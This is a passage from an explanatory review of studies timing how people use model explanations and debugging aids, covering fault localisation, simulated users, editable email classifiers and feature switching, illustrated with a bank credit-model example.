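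The simulation has four parts. The first is memory. Each time the simulated reader sees or recalls an item, the item becomes easier to recall, and then it fades. Its strength is

strength = ln(sum of 1/√t) − mismatches + random noise

where t is the time since each previous use, and mismatches are details that don't fit what the reader is looking for. If the developer read the phone weight 4 and 25 seconds ago, the sum is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the strength is −0.36 before noise. If she read it only once, 100 seconds ago, the strength is −2.3. Recall fails when the strength is below a threshold.

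The simulated reader has to remember one item for each weight. For a tree, it has to remember three items at each step (the input tested, the threshold and where the branch leads), plus the answer at the end. A path with three steps therefore has ten items, and forgetting any one of them can stop the reader from following the path to the answer. A reader who forgets a minor weight can still make a good guess.

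The second part turns what the reader has worked out into a decision, using the diffusion model described earlier. With weights, the evidence is clear when the contributions mostly point the same way:

evidence = |sum of contributions| / sum of their absolute values

For the declined applicant, the contributions are 6 for income, −4 for debt, 1 for years, −3 for the phone and −1 for the constant. They sum to −1, but their absolute values sum to 15, so the evidence is only 0.07. The simulated reader would answer slowly and often be wrong. In a tree, evidence depends on how far each value lies from its threshold, so a debt of 4 against a threshold of 3.5 also gives fairly weak evidence.

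The third part adds one second for each item read and two for each mental calculation. By a rough count, calculating the bank's score requires reading nine numbers and doing seven calculations, which takes 23 seconds plus the time to decide. Checking all four conditions of the bank's rule requires reading eight numbers, which takes eight seconds. A hurried reader could also get through the weights in eight seconds by looking only at income and debt, the two largest contributions. But 6 − 4 is positive, so he would predict an approval, and the model declined the application.

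The fourth part is a controller that picks a strategy and how much effort to spend on it. It is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to balance the chance of a correct answer against the time taken. The simulation answers at random in 5% of decisions to allow for slips.

### When rules or weights are cheaper

Rawshan and colleagues compared CoXAM with 340 people, who used weights, a tree or both to make 27,600 decisions about wine quality or mushrooms. Weights helped most with wine, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. People's predictions became significantly less accurate when they had to use a tree from memory instead of on the screen, but this did not happen with weights. People also found it harder to work out how to reverse an output than to predict one.

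CoXAM reproduced most of these patterns. It also predicted people's answers better than four simpler models, including a linear model and a decision tree, but that comparison did not test how long people took. CoXAM's reading and calculation times came from earlier research, and for the task of reversing an output, it leaves out the time spent deciding. Its estimates of users' time and effort therefore have less support than its predictions of their answers.

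On this evidence, a tree takes less time and effort to use when the model depends on thresholds and the developer can keep the explanation in view. Weights suit a model whose effects are mostly linear, or a reader who has to remember the explanation across many cases. When the numbers in the study were large, approximate arithmetic with the weights worked less well than judging by sign and size. Earlier comparisons had conflicting results, and Rawshan and colleagues found no form that was consistently best.

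In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), two clinicians looked at SHAP scores for an average of 17 seconds and at explanations from AraucanaXAI, which draws a small decision tree, for more than 30 seconds. This fits the idea that weights are quicker to glance at. But the clinicians were thinking aloud, and two people are too few to show whether the longer look was worth it.

### Expertise, practice and the work after reading

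The predictions are of little use for estimating how long experts would take, because Rawshan and colleagues deliberately limited prior knowledge by calling the two outcomes "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of, say, edible and poisonous. A developer who knows the phone campaign would look at the phone weight first and might need only a few seconds. Poor chart readers are also missing, because COGAM's screening test excluded more than three-quarters of those who tried it. Poor chart readers would probably take longer than the formula predicts, and many people who have to read a model's explanations at work may be more like them than like the participants.

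COGAM and CoXAM only partly account for practice. Each person in the COGAM calibration saw a single explanation once, so the formula describes a first encounter. CoXAM allows memory to improve with use, but it still assigns one second to reading an item, even the hundredth time. The sleep scorers became faster with experience, which suggests that one second will be too high for regular users.

All these methods also stop measuring once the reader has understood the explanation or answered a question about it, so they can't be used to predict how long a developer will then spend examining the training data.

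## Do explanations help people find faults faster?

The time people take to find a fault includes the work they do after reading an explanation, such as checking the training data. Software engineers have timed people finding faults in ordinary programs since the 1980s. Ordinary programs are easier to start with than models because programmers write the rules as code, and a researcher can usually point to the faulty line.

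### Ranking lines by suspicion

Fault localisation means finding the part of a program that causes a failure. Tools that automate it usually run a set of tests, record which lines of code each test executes, and rank the lines by how closely they go together with failure. Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *Enlightened Debugging* (2018), adapt a common formula called Ochiai, which in its original form is

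suspicion = failing tests that ran the line / √(all failing tests × all tests that ran the line)

For example, Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), recorded ten games of Tetris to use as tests. The program had a fault that made square blocks rise when the player rotated them, and this happened in only two of the games. If those two games count as failures, a line that ran only in them scores 2 / √(2 × 2) = 1, and a line that ran in all ten scores 2 / √(2 × 10) = 0.45. Every line that runs only when a square rotates gets the top score, faulty or not, so the developer still has to choose among them. (Parnin and Orso themselves used a different formula, Tarantula, on the same kind of data.)

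Researchers usually score such a tool by the share of the program that a developer would inspect before reaching the fault, working down the list from the top. This score predicts users' effort without observing any users. Rößler, in *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?*, points out that scoring tools this way means assuming that developers go through the list in order and recognise the faulty line when they see it, without any context. Rößler also doubts that a bug has a single correct location, because developers can often fix it equally well in several places.

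### Rank 83 of 4,408

Parnin and Orso also planned a harder task with NanoXML, a library of 4,408 lines that reads XML files. The faulty line was 83rd on the list, so a developer would have to inspect only 1.9% of the lines (the paper gives 1.8%). But at 30 seconds a line, inspecting 83 lines would take more than 40 minutes, and participants had 30 minutes for the whole task. In a program of four million lines, the same percentage would mean reading about 75,000 lines.

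In the main experiment, 24 graduate students looked for both faults. Half had the ranked list for Tetris and only the usual debugging tools for NanoXML, and the other half had the reverse. Eighteen found the Tetris fault and ten found the NanoXML fault.

| Average time (minutes:seconds) | With the list | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| Tetris, only the ten people who finished both tasks | 8:51 | 14:28 |
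| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant. Parnin and Orso conclude that the list made experts faster on the easier task. In an earlier round with 34 students, the time saved on Tetris was also significant, but a flaw in the NanoXML ranking spoiled the rest of that experiment.

The "experts" were the people who finished both tasks in time, and the label may not mean much. Without the list, they took about as long over Tetris as everyone else (14:28 against 14:14). They were also grouped only after the experiment, so the list may have affected who qualified. The averages suggest that weaker programmers lost time with the list. If the people who finished were split evenly between the two conditions, those who solved only Tetris took about 17 minutes with the list and 14 without. This is a rough estimate for eight people, but it is consistent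 with the logs of how participants read the list. Those who finished neither task went through it almost line by line, as the inspected-code score assumes. The others skipped ten positions at a time on average, and many of them looked for lines that matched a guess they had already made.

Participants took longer to recognise the fault than to reach it. Of the ten who were logged clicking on the faulty line, only one then stopped using the tool. The other nine carried on for another ten minutes on average, so 61% of the time people spent on the tool's list of lines came after they had seen the faulty one. A list of lines does not show what values the program was handling or why a line is on the list, and participants asked for both.

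In a follow-up with ten more students, Parnin and Orso secretly changed where the faulty lines appeared in the ranked list. Moving the NanoXML fault up from 83rd to 16th place should have saved a lot of reading, but the group with the better list took 18 minutes 30 seconds on average, compared with 15 minutes 12 seconds for the other group. Moving the Tetris fault down from 7th to 35th place slowed people by about two and a half minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with five people in each group, only a very large difference could have reached significance.

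### Short lists that contain the answer

Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether such lists help. In 2016, Xie and colleagues reported that fault localisation could slightly weaken programmers' ability to detect faults. Xia, Bao and colleagues wrote in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* that the study used third-year students and artificial bugs in programs of 17 to 500 lines. A developer can read a 17-line program from start to finish, so a list would save little time.

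Xia and colleagues therefore recruited 36 professionals with three to four years' experience and had each try to fix four of 16 real bugs from four open-source projects totalling 257,000 lines. One group had a list of ten lines with the faulty line in the top five, another had a list with it in sixth to tenth place, and the third had no list. The bottom row of the table is a rough calculation that counts each failure as 45 minutes, the time Xia and colleagues suggested for each bug.

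| | Fault in first five | Fault sixth to tenth | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed, out of 48 | 47 | 45 | 37 |
| Average minutes per successful fix | 11.38 | 16.35 | 26.45 |
| Total minutes per bug fixed, with failures | 12.3 | 19.4 | 39.8 |

All three differences in time were significant. The published averages leave out failed attempts, most of which happened without a list, so they understate the time saved. One bug came from dividing a whole number by two and losing the remainder. None of the three people without a list fixed it, because the project is full of arithmetic that could have caused it. The three people who had the fault in the first five places on their list needed 7, 7.7 and 16 minutes. One of them stopped the program at the suspected line, saw a whole number where there should have been a fraction, and knew the cause.

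These results also help explain why moving the NanoXML fault to 16th place made no difference. Three-quarters of the professionals with a list checked the first five lines in order, but only a third went on to the sixth. A developer who stops after a handful of lines won't reach the 16th, let alone the 83rd. The number of lines above the fault is therefore what matters, and a percentage doesn't show it.

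However, Xia and colleagues simulated both tools, so the saving is closer to an upper limit than to what a real tool would achieve. Every list contained the fault, while a real tool's list may not. The researchers chose the other nine lines at random from the code that the failing test had run. A real tool would choose lines that are also associated with failure, which would make them more convincing false leads but perhaps also more useful clues.

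### Asking about values instead of lines

A second trial used the NanoXML fault with a different kind of help. Li and colleagues built a tool, Enlighten, that shows the developer one call of a method (a named piece of the program with its own inputs and outputs) and prompts the developer to identify which values look wrong. In one of their examples, a program removes an item from an empty pile and reduces the count from 0 to −1. The faulty line, which subtracts one, looks normal, but a pile clearly can't contain −1 items.

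Enlighten starts from the ranked lines and gives each value the highest suspicion score of any line that helped compute it. It multiplies that score by 1 plus the number of values the developer has marked as wrong that depend on this one. When the developer marks an output as wrong, Enlighten limits the search to code that ran during that call. An output marked as right counts as an extra passing test with ten times the usual weight. Enlighten then picks the next call for the developer to check.

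Twenty-four students with at least three years of programming experience each looked for one fault with Enlighten and one with their preferred debugging methods. Half worked on two easier faults and the other half on two harder ones, including the one in NanoXML. The last row of the table is calculated from the individual results.

| Faults | Found, usual methods | Found, Enlighten | Minutes, usual methods | Minutes, Enlighten |
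|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 15.5 | 9.4 |
| Harder | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 23.2 | 9.5 |
| NanoXML only | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |

The times again cover only the people who succeeded. Counting the five failures at the 30-minute limit raises the average for the harder faults without Enlighten from 23.2 to 26 minutes. The students who used their own methods on NanoXML took about as long as Parnin and Orso's students had, which makes the comparison between the two experiments more credible. The ranked list had not measurably reduced the time on this fault, while questions about values cut it by more than half. Participants could ask the researchers what a method was supposed to do, whether or not they were using the tool. That may have helped Enlighten users more, since they needed to know which values were correct.

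Whyline, an older tool, lets developers click on part of a program's display, ask a question such as why a rectangle is blue, and see the code responsible. Parnin and Orso describe a study in which 20 people investigated two real bugs in a 150,000-line program, and those using Whyline finished twice as fast as those using a traditional debugger.

### Help that points the wrong way

A tool can also suggest a finished correction, so researchers can directly test what happens when the help is wrong. *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) reports an experiment in which 40 students worked on real bugs in four conditions: with no suggestion, with the project developers' own correction, with a correct suggestion from a repair tool, or with a misleading suggestion from a repair tool. The misleading suggestions passed all the project's tests but did not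 properly fix the bug. The students knew that a suggestion might not help.

| Suggestion | Correct fixes submitted | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 24.9 |
| Misleading, from a tool | 20% | 23.5 |
| Correct, from a tool | 98% | 19.6 |
| Correct, from the developers | 89% | 16.6 |

Misleading suggestions did not save a significant amount of time, and 27 of the 40 people who received one submitted a fix that passed the tests but was wrong. Programming experience did not measurably reduce this risk. A correct suggestion from a tool raised the share of people who submitted a correct patch by a factor of 2.6. Eladawy and colleagues write that it made people about 140 times more likely to do so, but that figure is an odds ratio.

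Even with a correct suggestion, people took more than 15 minutes on average. They had to find out what the bug was and whether the suggestion fixed it, and people have to check every suggestion when a tool is sometimes wrong.

### From lines of code to models

A feature attribution is also a ranked list of possible causes. For the applicant whom the bank's model declined, the phone ranks first of four inputs, so the explanation would get nearly the best possible result on a measure like the inspected-code score. But most programmers did not recognise a faulty line when they clicked on it, and the bank's developer also has to find out whether the phone is really at fault. She may need longer than they did, because a programmer can run the line and look at the value, while she has to check the training data.

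Attributions do not suit every kind of fault. In *DeepSeer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which 27 people used LIME to detect a false correlation that a model had learned, which is the kind of fault the bank has. They also cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found that attributions were sometimes ineffective when the fault came from wrong labels in the training data or from inputs unlike any the model had seen.

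### Showing what the agent expected

In 2025, two teams timed people as they looked for a model's mistakes or their causes. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, studied a simulated robot that had learned by trial and error to make coffee in a small game world. The robot had also learned a world model, which predicts how the scene will change after each action. The researchers added a reverse model, which predicts what the scene must have looked like before an action. If a user thinks the robot should have picked up the milk, the reverse model can generate a scene in which it would have done so. The user can then compare this scene with the real one and spot what is missing.

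Seventy people recruited online watched four videos in which the robot failed because somebody had changed its surroundings. They had to choose which object was involved and what had happened to it, from 16 possible combinations. Everybody saw four snapshots from each video, and 37 people also saw, beside each snapshot, the scene the robot had expected.

| What had changed | Correct, with explanation | Correct, without | Minutes, with explanation | Minutes, without |
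|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary object removed | 27% | 3% | 4.37 | 3.80 |
| Necessary object moved | 86% | 33% | 3.27 | 3.75 |
| Necessary object blocked | 62% | 27% | 3.65 | 4.02 |
| Necessary object removed | 84% | 42% | 2.91 | 3.16 |
| All four | 65% | 27% | 3.55 | 3.68 |

People with the explanation were right more than twice as often as people without it, and took about as long. By the rate described earlier, they found 11 causes an hour instead of 4.3. They also reported a significantly lower workload on the NASA-TLX.

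Singh and colleagues conclude that the explanations add no processing time, which is slightly stronger than the data support. The published averages and spreads are consistent with a true difference anywhere from about 50 seconds saved to 30 seconds lost per video. The recorded time also includes watching the video and writing a short justification, which both groups had to do, so a real difference in diagnosis time would look small in the total.

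The task was easier than most debugging. One of the four snapshots always showed the moment when the robot first went wrong. In practice, a user would have to find that moment in the recording and compare another pair of pictures for every extra snapshot. Singh and colleagues also made the robots deliberately brittle by training each one in a scene that never changed, so that any change would confuse it. And participants were looking for a change in the kitchen rather than a fault in the model.

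### Choosing better examples

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested explanations by example. Its 98 participants judged whether a model had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were not expected to know. The explanation for each digit was three training images. The model was wrong on 18 of the 36 digits.

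The usual method picks the training images most similar to the digit in question, which can hide a mistake. If the model has misclassified an odd-looking 6 as a 7, the method picks the three 7s that look most like that 6, and they seem to confirm the answer. Ford and Keane's method picks typical 7s instead, so that the 6 looks out of place. It identifies the regions of the image that most affect the model's answer, builds a typical image of each digit from the median of every pixel, and chooses the three training images that differ least from the typical one in those regions.

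| | Typical examples | Most similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 70% | 65% |
| Wrong judgements | 17% | 21% |
| Agreement with the model when it was wrong (1 to 5) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Agreement with the model when it was right (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Average time per digit (seconds) | 12.93 | 15.68 |

Participants were both faster and more accurate with typical examples, so a speed–accuracy trade-off can't explain the result. Agreement fell when the model was wrong and barely changed when it was right, as it should with a debugging aid. Yet participants did not rate the typical examples as more helpful. Ford and Keane did not measure workload.

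Part of the time saving could come from repetition rather than from clearer examples. As printed, the formula for choosing examples compares each training image with the typical image but leaves out the digit being explained. Unless the method first narrows down the candidates for each digit, every digit that the model classifies as a 7 comes with the same three pictures. With 36 digits and six possible classes, participants would have seen each set about six times and could soon have stopped studying it. That would still be a real advantage for a developer who checks many outputs.

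The saving of 2.75 seconds per digit adds up to about a minute and a half over the whole test. It applies only to noticing that an output is wrong, because participants did not have to work out why the model had misread the digit.

DeepSeer is a tool for finding out why models that read text one word at a time make wrong predictions. It groups the model's many internal states into a small diagram, shows which words and phrases lead to each state, and lets the user follow a single sentence through the diagram. Wang and colleagues gave 28 programmers either DeepSeer or LIME, which highlights influential words. Those with DeepSeer identified the causes of wrong predictions more accurately and made more useful suggestions for improving the model. DeepSeer collects patterns, such as a phrase that causes problems in many sentences, that a developer using LIME would have to notice while reading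 highlights one sentence at a time. But DeepSeer has three linked views and is a much larger tool to learn.

### Simulated users

Recruiting programmers is expensive, so Li and colleagues first tested Enlighten with a simulated developer, a program that answered its questions about 27 real faults and 1,780 artificial ones. Enlighten found 85% of the real faults and 96% of the artificial ones within ten answers. They also used the simulation to test parts of the design that would have required many more participants to test with people. For example, removing the rule that raises the score of values linked to known errors increased the average number of answers needed for a real fault from 4.8 to 10.1.

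The simulation correctly predicted that Enlighten would be useful, but it measured effort less reliably. Most participants needed exactly as many answers as a developer who makes no mistakes, but the average was 67% higher because some people needed many more. The simulation may also have overestimated the effort for one fault. The simulated developer failed on it after 100 questions because it judged a piece of text one character at a time, but Li and colleagues suspect that a person would have noticed the error at a glance.

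More importantly, a count of answers doesn't measure how long each one takes. Several participants reported spending a long time reading a method's code before they discovered that they could have judged it by its values alone. The simulation could not have predicted this, because the simulated developer never reads code. A more realistic simulation could add a time for each answer, as CoXAM does for each item read, but someone would first have to time people answering.

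### Time outside the measurement

Even studies that time people usually leave out the time spent learning the tool. Li and colleagues had participants read a tutorial before the task, and several found it hard to learn Enlighten in the time available. Given the time savings Li and colleagues measured, a user would make up an extra half hour of learning after finding five of the easier faults or three of the harder ones.

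Preparation can also take time. Parnin and Orso warn that collecting the data for a ranked list and marking each test as passed or failed by hand may take more time than the list saves. In their experiment, they had done all this in advance. For a model, this work includes choosing which outputs to explain and deciding which of them are wrong. Ford and Keane also did this for their participants, who received a set in which half the outputs were mistakes. If only one output in fifty is wrong, a developer who spends 12.93 seconds on each needs roughly 11 minutes per mistake. She may also become less attentive when almost everything she checks is correct.

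### Compared with no explanation

The studies of ordinary software all included people who worked without the aid. Only one of the three studies of models, by Singh and colleagues, did. Ford and Keane compared two ways of choosing examples, and Wang and colleagues compared DeepSeer with LIME, so their results can help people choose between explanations but can't show that any of them is better than none. In Ford and Keane's study, the participants who saw the most similar examples may even have done worse than they would have with no examples, if the pictures made wrong answers look right.

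In ordinary software, a debugging aid saves a lot of time when it leaves only a few things to check and the developer can recognise the fault among them. A list with the fault in the first five places meets both conditions, as does a wrong value shown next to its inputs, but a list with the fault in 83rd place meets neither. The scenes from the reverse world model also make the problem easy to recognise, though they helped people find more causes rather than answer faster.

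That difference may come more from when people stop than from how models differ from software. A programmer can rerun the tests and stops once they pass, so better help shortens the search. Singh and colleagues' participants could submit an answer whether or not they had found the cause, and those without an explanation probably gave up and guessed after about as long as the others took to find it. The bank's developer is in a similar position, because she has no test that passes once she has understood why the model penalises phone applicants. A good explanation may therefore not shorten her search, but it can keep her from correcting the wrong thing.

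## How much work does it take to correct a model through its explanations?

Once the bank's developer knows the phone penalty is a mistake, she still has to remove it. She could retrain the model without the phone input. It would be quicker if the explanation showed the weight of −3 next to "phone" and let her drag it to zero, because she could find and fix the fault in the same place.

In explanatory debugging, the system shows why it made a prediction, the user changes the reasons, and the system updates its predictions and shows the new reasons. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey covering models that process text, notes that people can repeat this cycle, fixing serious faults first and finer ones later. The user's work in each round includes reading the explanation, choosing a change, making it and checking what else it affected.

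### An email sorter with editable reasons

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, an email program that sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. When the user selects a message, a word cloud shows which words in the message influenced the prediction. Larger words are stronger evidence, and each word's colour shows which folder it supports. A second panel lists every word the classifier uses, with bars showing how likely the word is to appear in each folder.

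Users can add or remove words, drag a bar up or down, or label a message by filing it themselves. They can also undo any number of changes to the words. The list starts with ten words to avoid overwhelming people. In tests without users, a list of 50 words did not make the classifier more accurate.

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each folder a score:

score = folder's share of all filed messages × probability of each listed word in the message

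The probability of a word in a folder is

(occurrences of the word + its bonus) / (occurrences of all listed words + all bonuses)

The bonus is normally 1, so a word that has never appeared in the folder doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. When the user drags a word's bar up, EluciDebug raises that word's bonus, as if the word had occurred more often.

Suppose each folder holds five messages, and the ten listed words occur 40 times in each folder. "Goal" occurs four times in hockey and once in baseball, while "season" occurs once in hockey and five times in baseball. A new message contains "goal" and "season" once each. The folder shares are equal, so they can be left out of the scores. Hockey scores 5/50 × 2/50 = 0.0040 and baseball scores 2/50 × 6/50 = 0.0048, so the classifier predicts baseball with 55% confidence. If the user raises the hockey bonus for "goal" from 1 to 6, hockey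 scores 10/55 × 2/55 = 0.0066, and the prediction changes to hockey with 58% confidence.

The same edit lowers the probability of every other hockey word, because the bonuses increase the denominator that all hockey words share. A borderline hockey message that doesn't mention goals could therefore move to baseball. EluciDebug marks each changed prediction with a grey background and uses arrows to show whether its confidence rose or fell.

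### Thirty minutes of editing or labelling

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. After a short tutorial and three minutes of practice, everyone had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. They started with five labelled messages about each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones.

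The table uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of messages put in a folder that belong there) and recall (the share of messages belonging in a folder that are put there). The score runs from 0 to 1, and the gain per action is in hundredths of a point.

| | Labelling only | Labelling and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | – | 61 |
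| Messages viewed | 296 | 151 |
| F1 gain per action, short word list | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Final F1, short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1, all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The paper states that people using EluciDebug corrected mistakes "up to twice as efficiently". This is the gain per action, meaning per label or per change to a word. The labelling group took an action about every 10 seconds and the editing group about every 17, including reading time. The editing group's gain per minute was therefore only about a quarter higher, by a rough calculation from the averages.

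Early actions usually improve a classifier most, so dividing the improvement by the number of actions favours the group that took fewer actions. Kulesza and colleagues also compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, up to 100, and the labelling group never did better. But a label takes less time than an edit. If both groups labelled at the same speed, each edit took about 22 seconds, longer than labelling two items.

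The result reversed when Kulesza and colleagues later retrained the classifiers on all the words in the labelled messages. The labelling group then reached 0.94, the best score in the study. The short list of words made the explanation readable but kept the classifier from making full use of 182 labels. Somebody with plenty of messages and half an hour to spare would have done better to label them and use every word.

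This comparison holds time equal, but it tests how well people can train a classifier that has seen too few examples. The problem with the bank's model is instead a misleading pattern in its training data. Labelling more applications from the same sales campaign, however quickly, would only reinforce the phone penalty, while a single edit could remove it.

### Understanding and workload

The editing group's understanding score was 52% higher than the labelling group's. Participants had to predict which folder the classifier would put each of 12 short messages in, and explain why. Four of the 5.4 points separating the groups came from words with no obvious link to the topic. Only the editing group had a list of important words beside the test, so some of its advantage may come from looking up the answers.

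Neither group understood much about the effect of folder size. The editing group scored 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it and the labelling group 0.6, although EluciDebug displayed the folder sizes with every explanation. People who understood the classifier better tended to end up with a better one, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

Kulesza and colleagues found no evidence of a difference in workload on the NASA-TLX, though they did not publish the scores. The extra reading and deciding therefore did not noticeably add to the effort people reported, at least over half an hour. The editing group also rated its version as slightly more helpful (4.8 out of 6, against 4.3).

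### Choosing among 6,000 words

EluciDebug's short list and arrows address problems that users had with an earlier email sorter. In *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) had 11 pairs of students work with that sorter, which displayed all the roughly 6,000 words in its messages. Users could ask why a message would go to one folder and not another, then drag the bars in the answer. The pairs had 40 minutes to file 50 messages from the energy company Enron into five folders while improving the sorter's predictions.

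The students filed 16 messages on average, or one every two and a half minutes, and ran into 29 obstacles. Talking while they worked slowed them down, and the messages belonged to strangers. Forty per cent of the obstacles were about which word or message to change, and another 28% were about how a change had affected, or would affect, other predictions. When students had trouble choosing a word, they often had the same trouble again immediately afterwards. Obstacles were as common at the end of the 40-minute session as at the beginning, so practice did not noticeably help.

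Of participants' requests for information, 42% were for specific advice on how to fix the program, such as which word to adjust and by how much. Kulesza and colleagues suggest showing only words that could change the prediction, but warn that this could hide a rare word that matters.

EluciDebug's short word list reduced this problem but didn't remove it. On average, participants deleted 7.4 of the ten words it started with and added 34.5 of their own. Adding and removing words made up 70% of their edits, and adjusting the bars made up the other 30%. This fits a finding cited in the 2021 survey that people, especially lay people, are bad at correcting the numbers in an explanation.

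In some systems, the user therefore only has to say which category a word supports. In one study described in the survey, the program then raised the word's weight by 20% for that category and lowered it by 20% for the other, so the user no longer had to decide how far to move a bar. According to the survey, this worked well, but it is unclear whether 20% is the best amount.

### Corrections that do more harm than good

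Time spent on explanations is wasted if the corrections make the model worse. In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested AutoCoder, a program that learns to assign categories to passages in interview transcripts, a task that researchers often spend hours doing by hand. Users could correct a category and highlight the words or punctuation that justified it, and the program treated these as strong evidence when categorizing similar passages.

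Seventy-four people each tried two of four versions of a program, in a main task that lasted an hour. All four versions gave reasons for each prediction and marked predictions that had changed. The "logic" version also gave reasons based on missing words and showed how many passages each reason could affect. The "runtime" version instead showed the program's confidence and how often it used each category. The third version had all these additions, and the fourth had none.

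Kulesza and colleagues compared each participant's program with one trained only on the same person's corrected categories. In the runtime version, highlighted reasons improved the F1 score significantly, by 18% on average, though individual results ranged from 33% worse to 204% better. In the other three versions, there was no significant improvement overall, and many of the changes did more harm than good.

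Even the 18% probably overstates the benefit of giving reasons, because the comparison program did not get the extra labels people could have provided in the time they spent highlighting words. Someone with a small set of transcripts could instead categorise them all by hand, which Kulesza and colleagues acknowledge could be faster than fixing the program.

Participants also reported more frustration, mental demand and effort with the logic version than with the others, and many found the reasons based on missing words confusing. People did better with information about what the program was doing than with more detail about its rules. But the runtime display could mislead them. One participant used the confidence chart to settle undecided cases, so the program's guess could end up as a training label.

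### Marking the words or pixels that matter

Bars that correspond directly to the model's weights are practical only for simple models. In a neural network, a single weight rarely means anything to a user, so later methods ask for other kinds of correction. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, review many of them. The unit of work differs between methods:

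| Type of correction | What the user does each time | What the work grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Read an example and choose the answer | Number of examples |
| Adjusting a weight | Choose a word and move its bar | Number of misleading words |
| Marking words or pixels | Read one explanation and mark what should not matter | Number of outputs inspected |
| Switching off a feature | Judge what one part of the network responds to | Number of features |

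Marking takes more work than labelling the same example, because the user has to read the explanation as well. In return, the model learns which evidence to ignore. One approach, CAIPI, creates new training examples from the user's marks. Others add a penalty during training:

training loss = prediction error + λ × mismatch between the model's explanation and the user's marks

The number λ sets how strongly the marks count. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty of this kind in a tool that lets people correct explanations in a web browser and updates the model in real time. Users wait less for the next explanation but still have to read it.

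Each marked explanation covers only one output, so inspecting an explanation for every output takes a lot of effort. The survey describes ways to reduce the number of explanations to inspect, such as explaining only wrong predictions or choosing a small set that don't repeat each other. The bank's developer would need an hour to read forty explanations. She could label about 360 short messages in that time at the labeling speed from the hockey study.

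Teso and colleagues write that a few explanations can often replace many labels. But the number of examples saved doesn't show how much time is saved, for the same reason that gain per action didn't in EluciDebug. Some tests also use simulated users. In one described in the survey, a program treated 20% of the words as relevant and answered every question from that list. Like the tests of Enlighten with a simulated developer, this test can't show how long people would take.

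### Switching off whole features

A user can correct many outputs at once by disabling a faulty part of the model. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) does this with small neural networks that convert a text into 30 numbers, or features, before choosing a category. For each feature, a word cloud shows the phrases that activate it most. People say which category the phrases suggest, and if the majority disagrees with how the model uses the feature, FIND sets that feature's influence to zero. It then retrains the last layer of the network.

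Ten online workers judged each word cloud, which makes 300 judgements per model. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report no working times, but at 10 seconds per judgement, the labelling speed in the hockey study, the work would take 50 minutes per model. The table shows averages over three models per task. The gender gap measures how much the false-alarm rates for texts about men and texts about women differ from the overall rate, so lower is better.

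| Task and judges | Features switched off | F1 on the original kind of text | Intended improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, online workers | 11.3 | 0.950 → 0.934 | Gender gap 0.250 → 0.163 |
| Same, one annotator | 12 | 0.950 → 0.933 | Gender gap 0.250 → 0.118 |
| Abusive or not, online workers | 12 | 0.783 → 0.770 | Gender gap 0.232 → 0.303 |
| Same, one annotator | 18 | 0.783 → 0.743 | Gender gap 0.232 → 0.205 |
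| Christianity or atheism, online workers | 14.3 | 0.853 → 0.828 | F1 on other web pages 0.731 → 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews, online workers | 6 | 0.862 → 0.856 | F1 on music reviews 0.695 → 0.701 |

Most corrections achieved their aim with a small loss of accuracy on the original kind of text. For abusive language, however, the workers' choices increased the gender gap. Many features responded to phrases that combined abuse with a reference to women, and the workers kept these features because the abuse was relevant. A single annotator then switched off every feature that involved gender words, which narrowed the gap but lowered F1 by four points.

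That annotator made 30 judgements per model instead of 300 and got a smaller gender gap on both tasks. The stricter rule probably explains this. It came from studying the first results, so the total effort includes the time needed to work it out. Still, improving the instructions may be a better use of time than asking nine extra people.

FIND was not compared with labelling more data. In a preliminary test on product reviews, the models had only 100 training examples, and disabling the ten features that workers rated worst lowered F1 from 0.829 to 0.821. Instead of making 300 judgements about features, the workers could have labelled 300 more reviews, which would have quadrupled the training data. Labelling would be less useful for classifying biographies of surgeons and nurses, because new biographies would probably contain the same gender imbalance.

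The work also grows with the size of the network. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 768 features before its final layer. Judging them all at 10 seconds each would take one person over two hours, so having ten people each do it would take about 21 hours of work in total. One feature can respond to both useful and harmful patterns, and switching it off removes both.

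### Checking what else changed

Correcting one output can be quick, but finding out how the correction affected the others may take much longer. Suppose the bank's developer reduces the weight of debt from 1 to 0.7 to get the declined applicant approved. Her score rises from −1 to 0.2, so the model approves her. But it now also approves an online applicant with an income of 2, a debt of 6 and four years in the job, whose score rises from −1 to 0.8. The phone penalty remains, and the model is now too lenient about debt.

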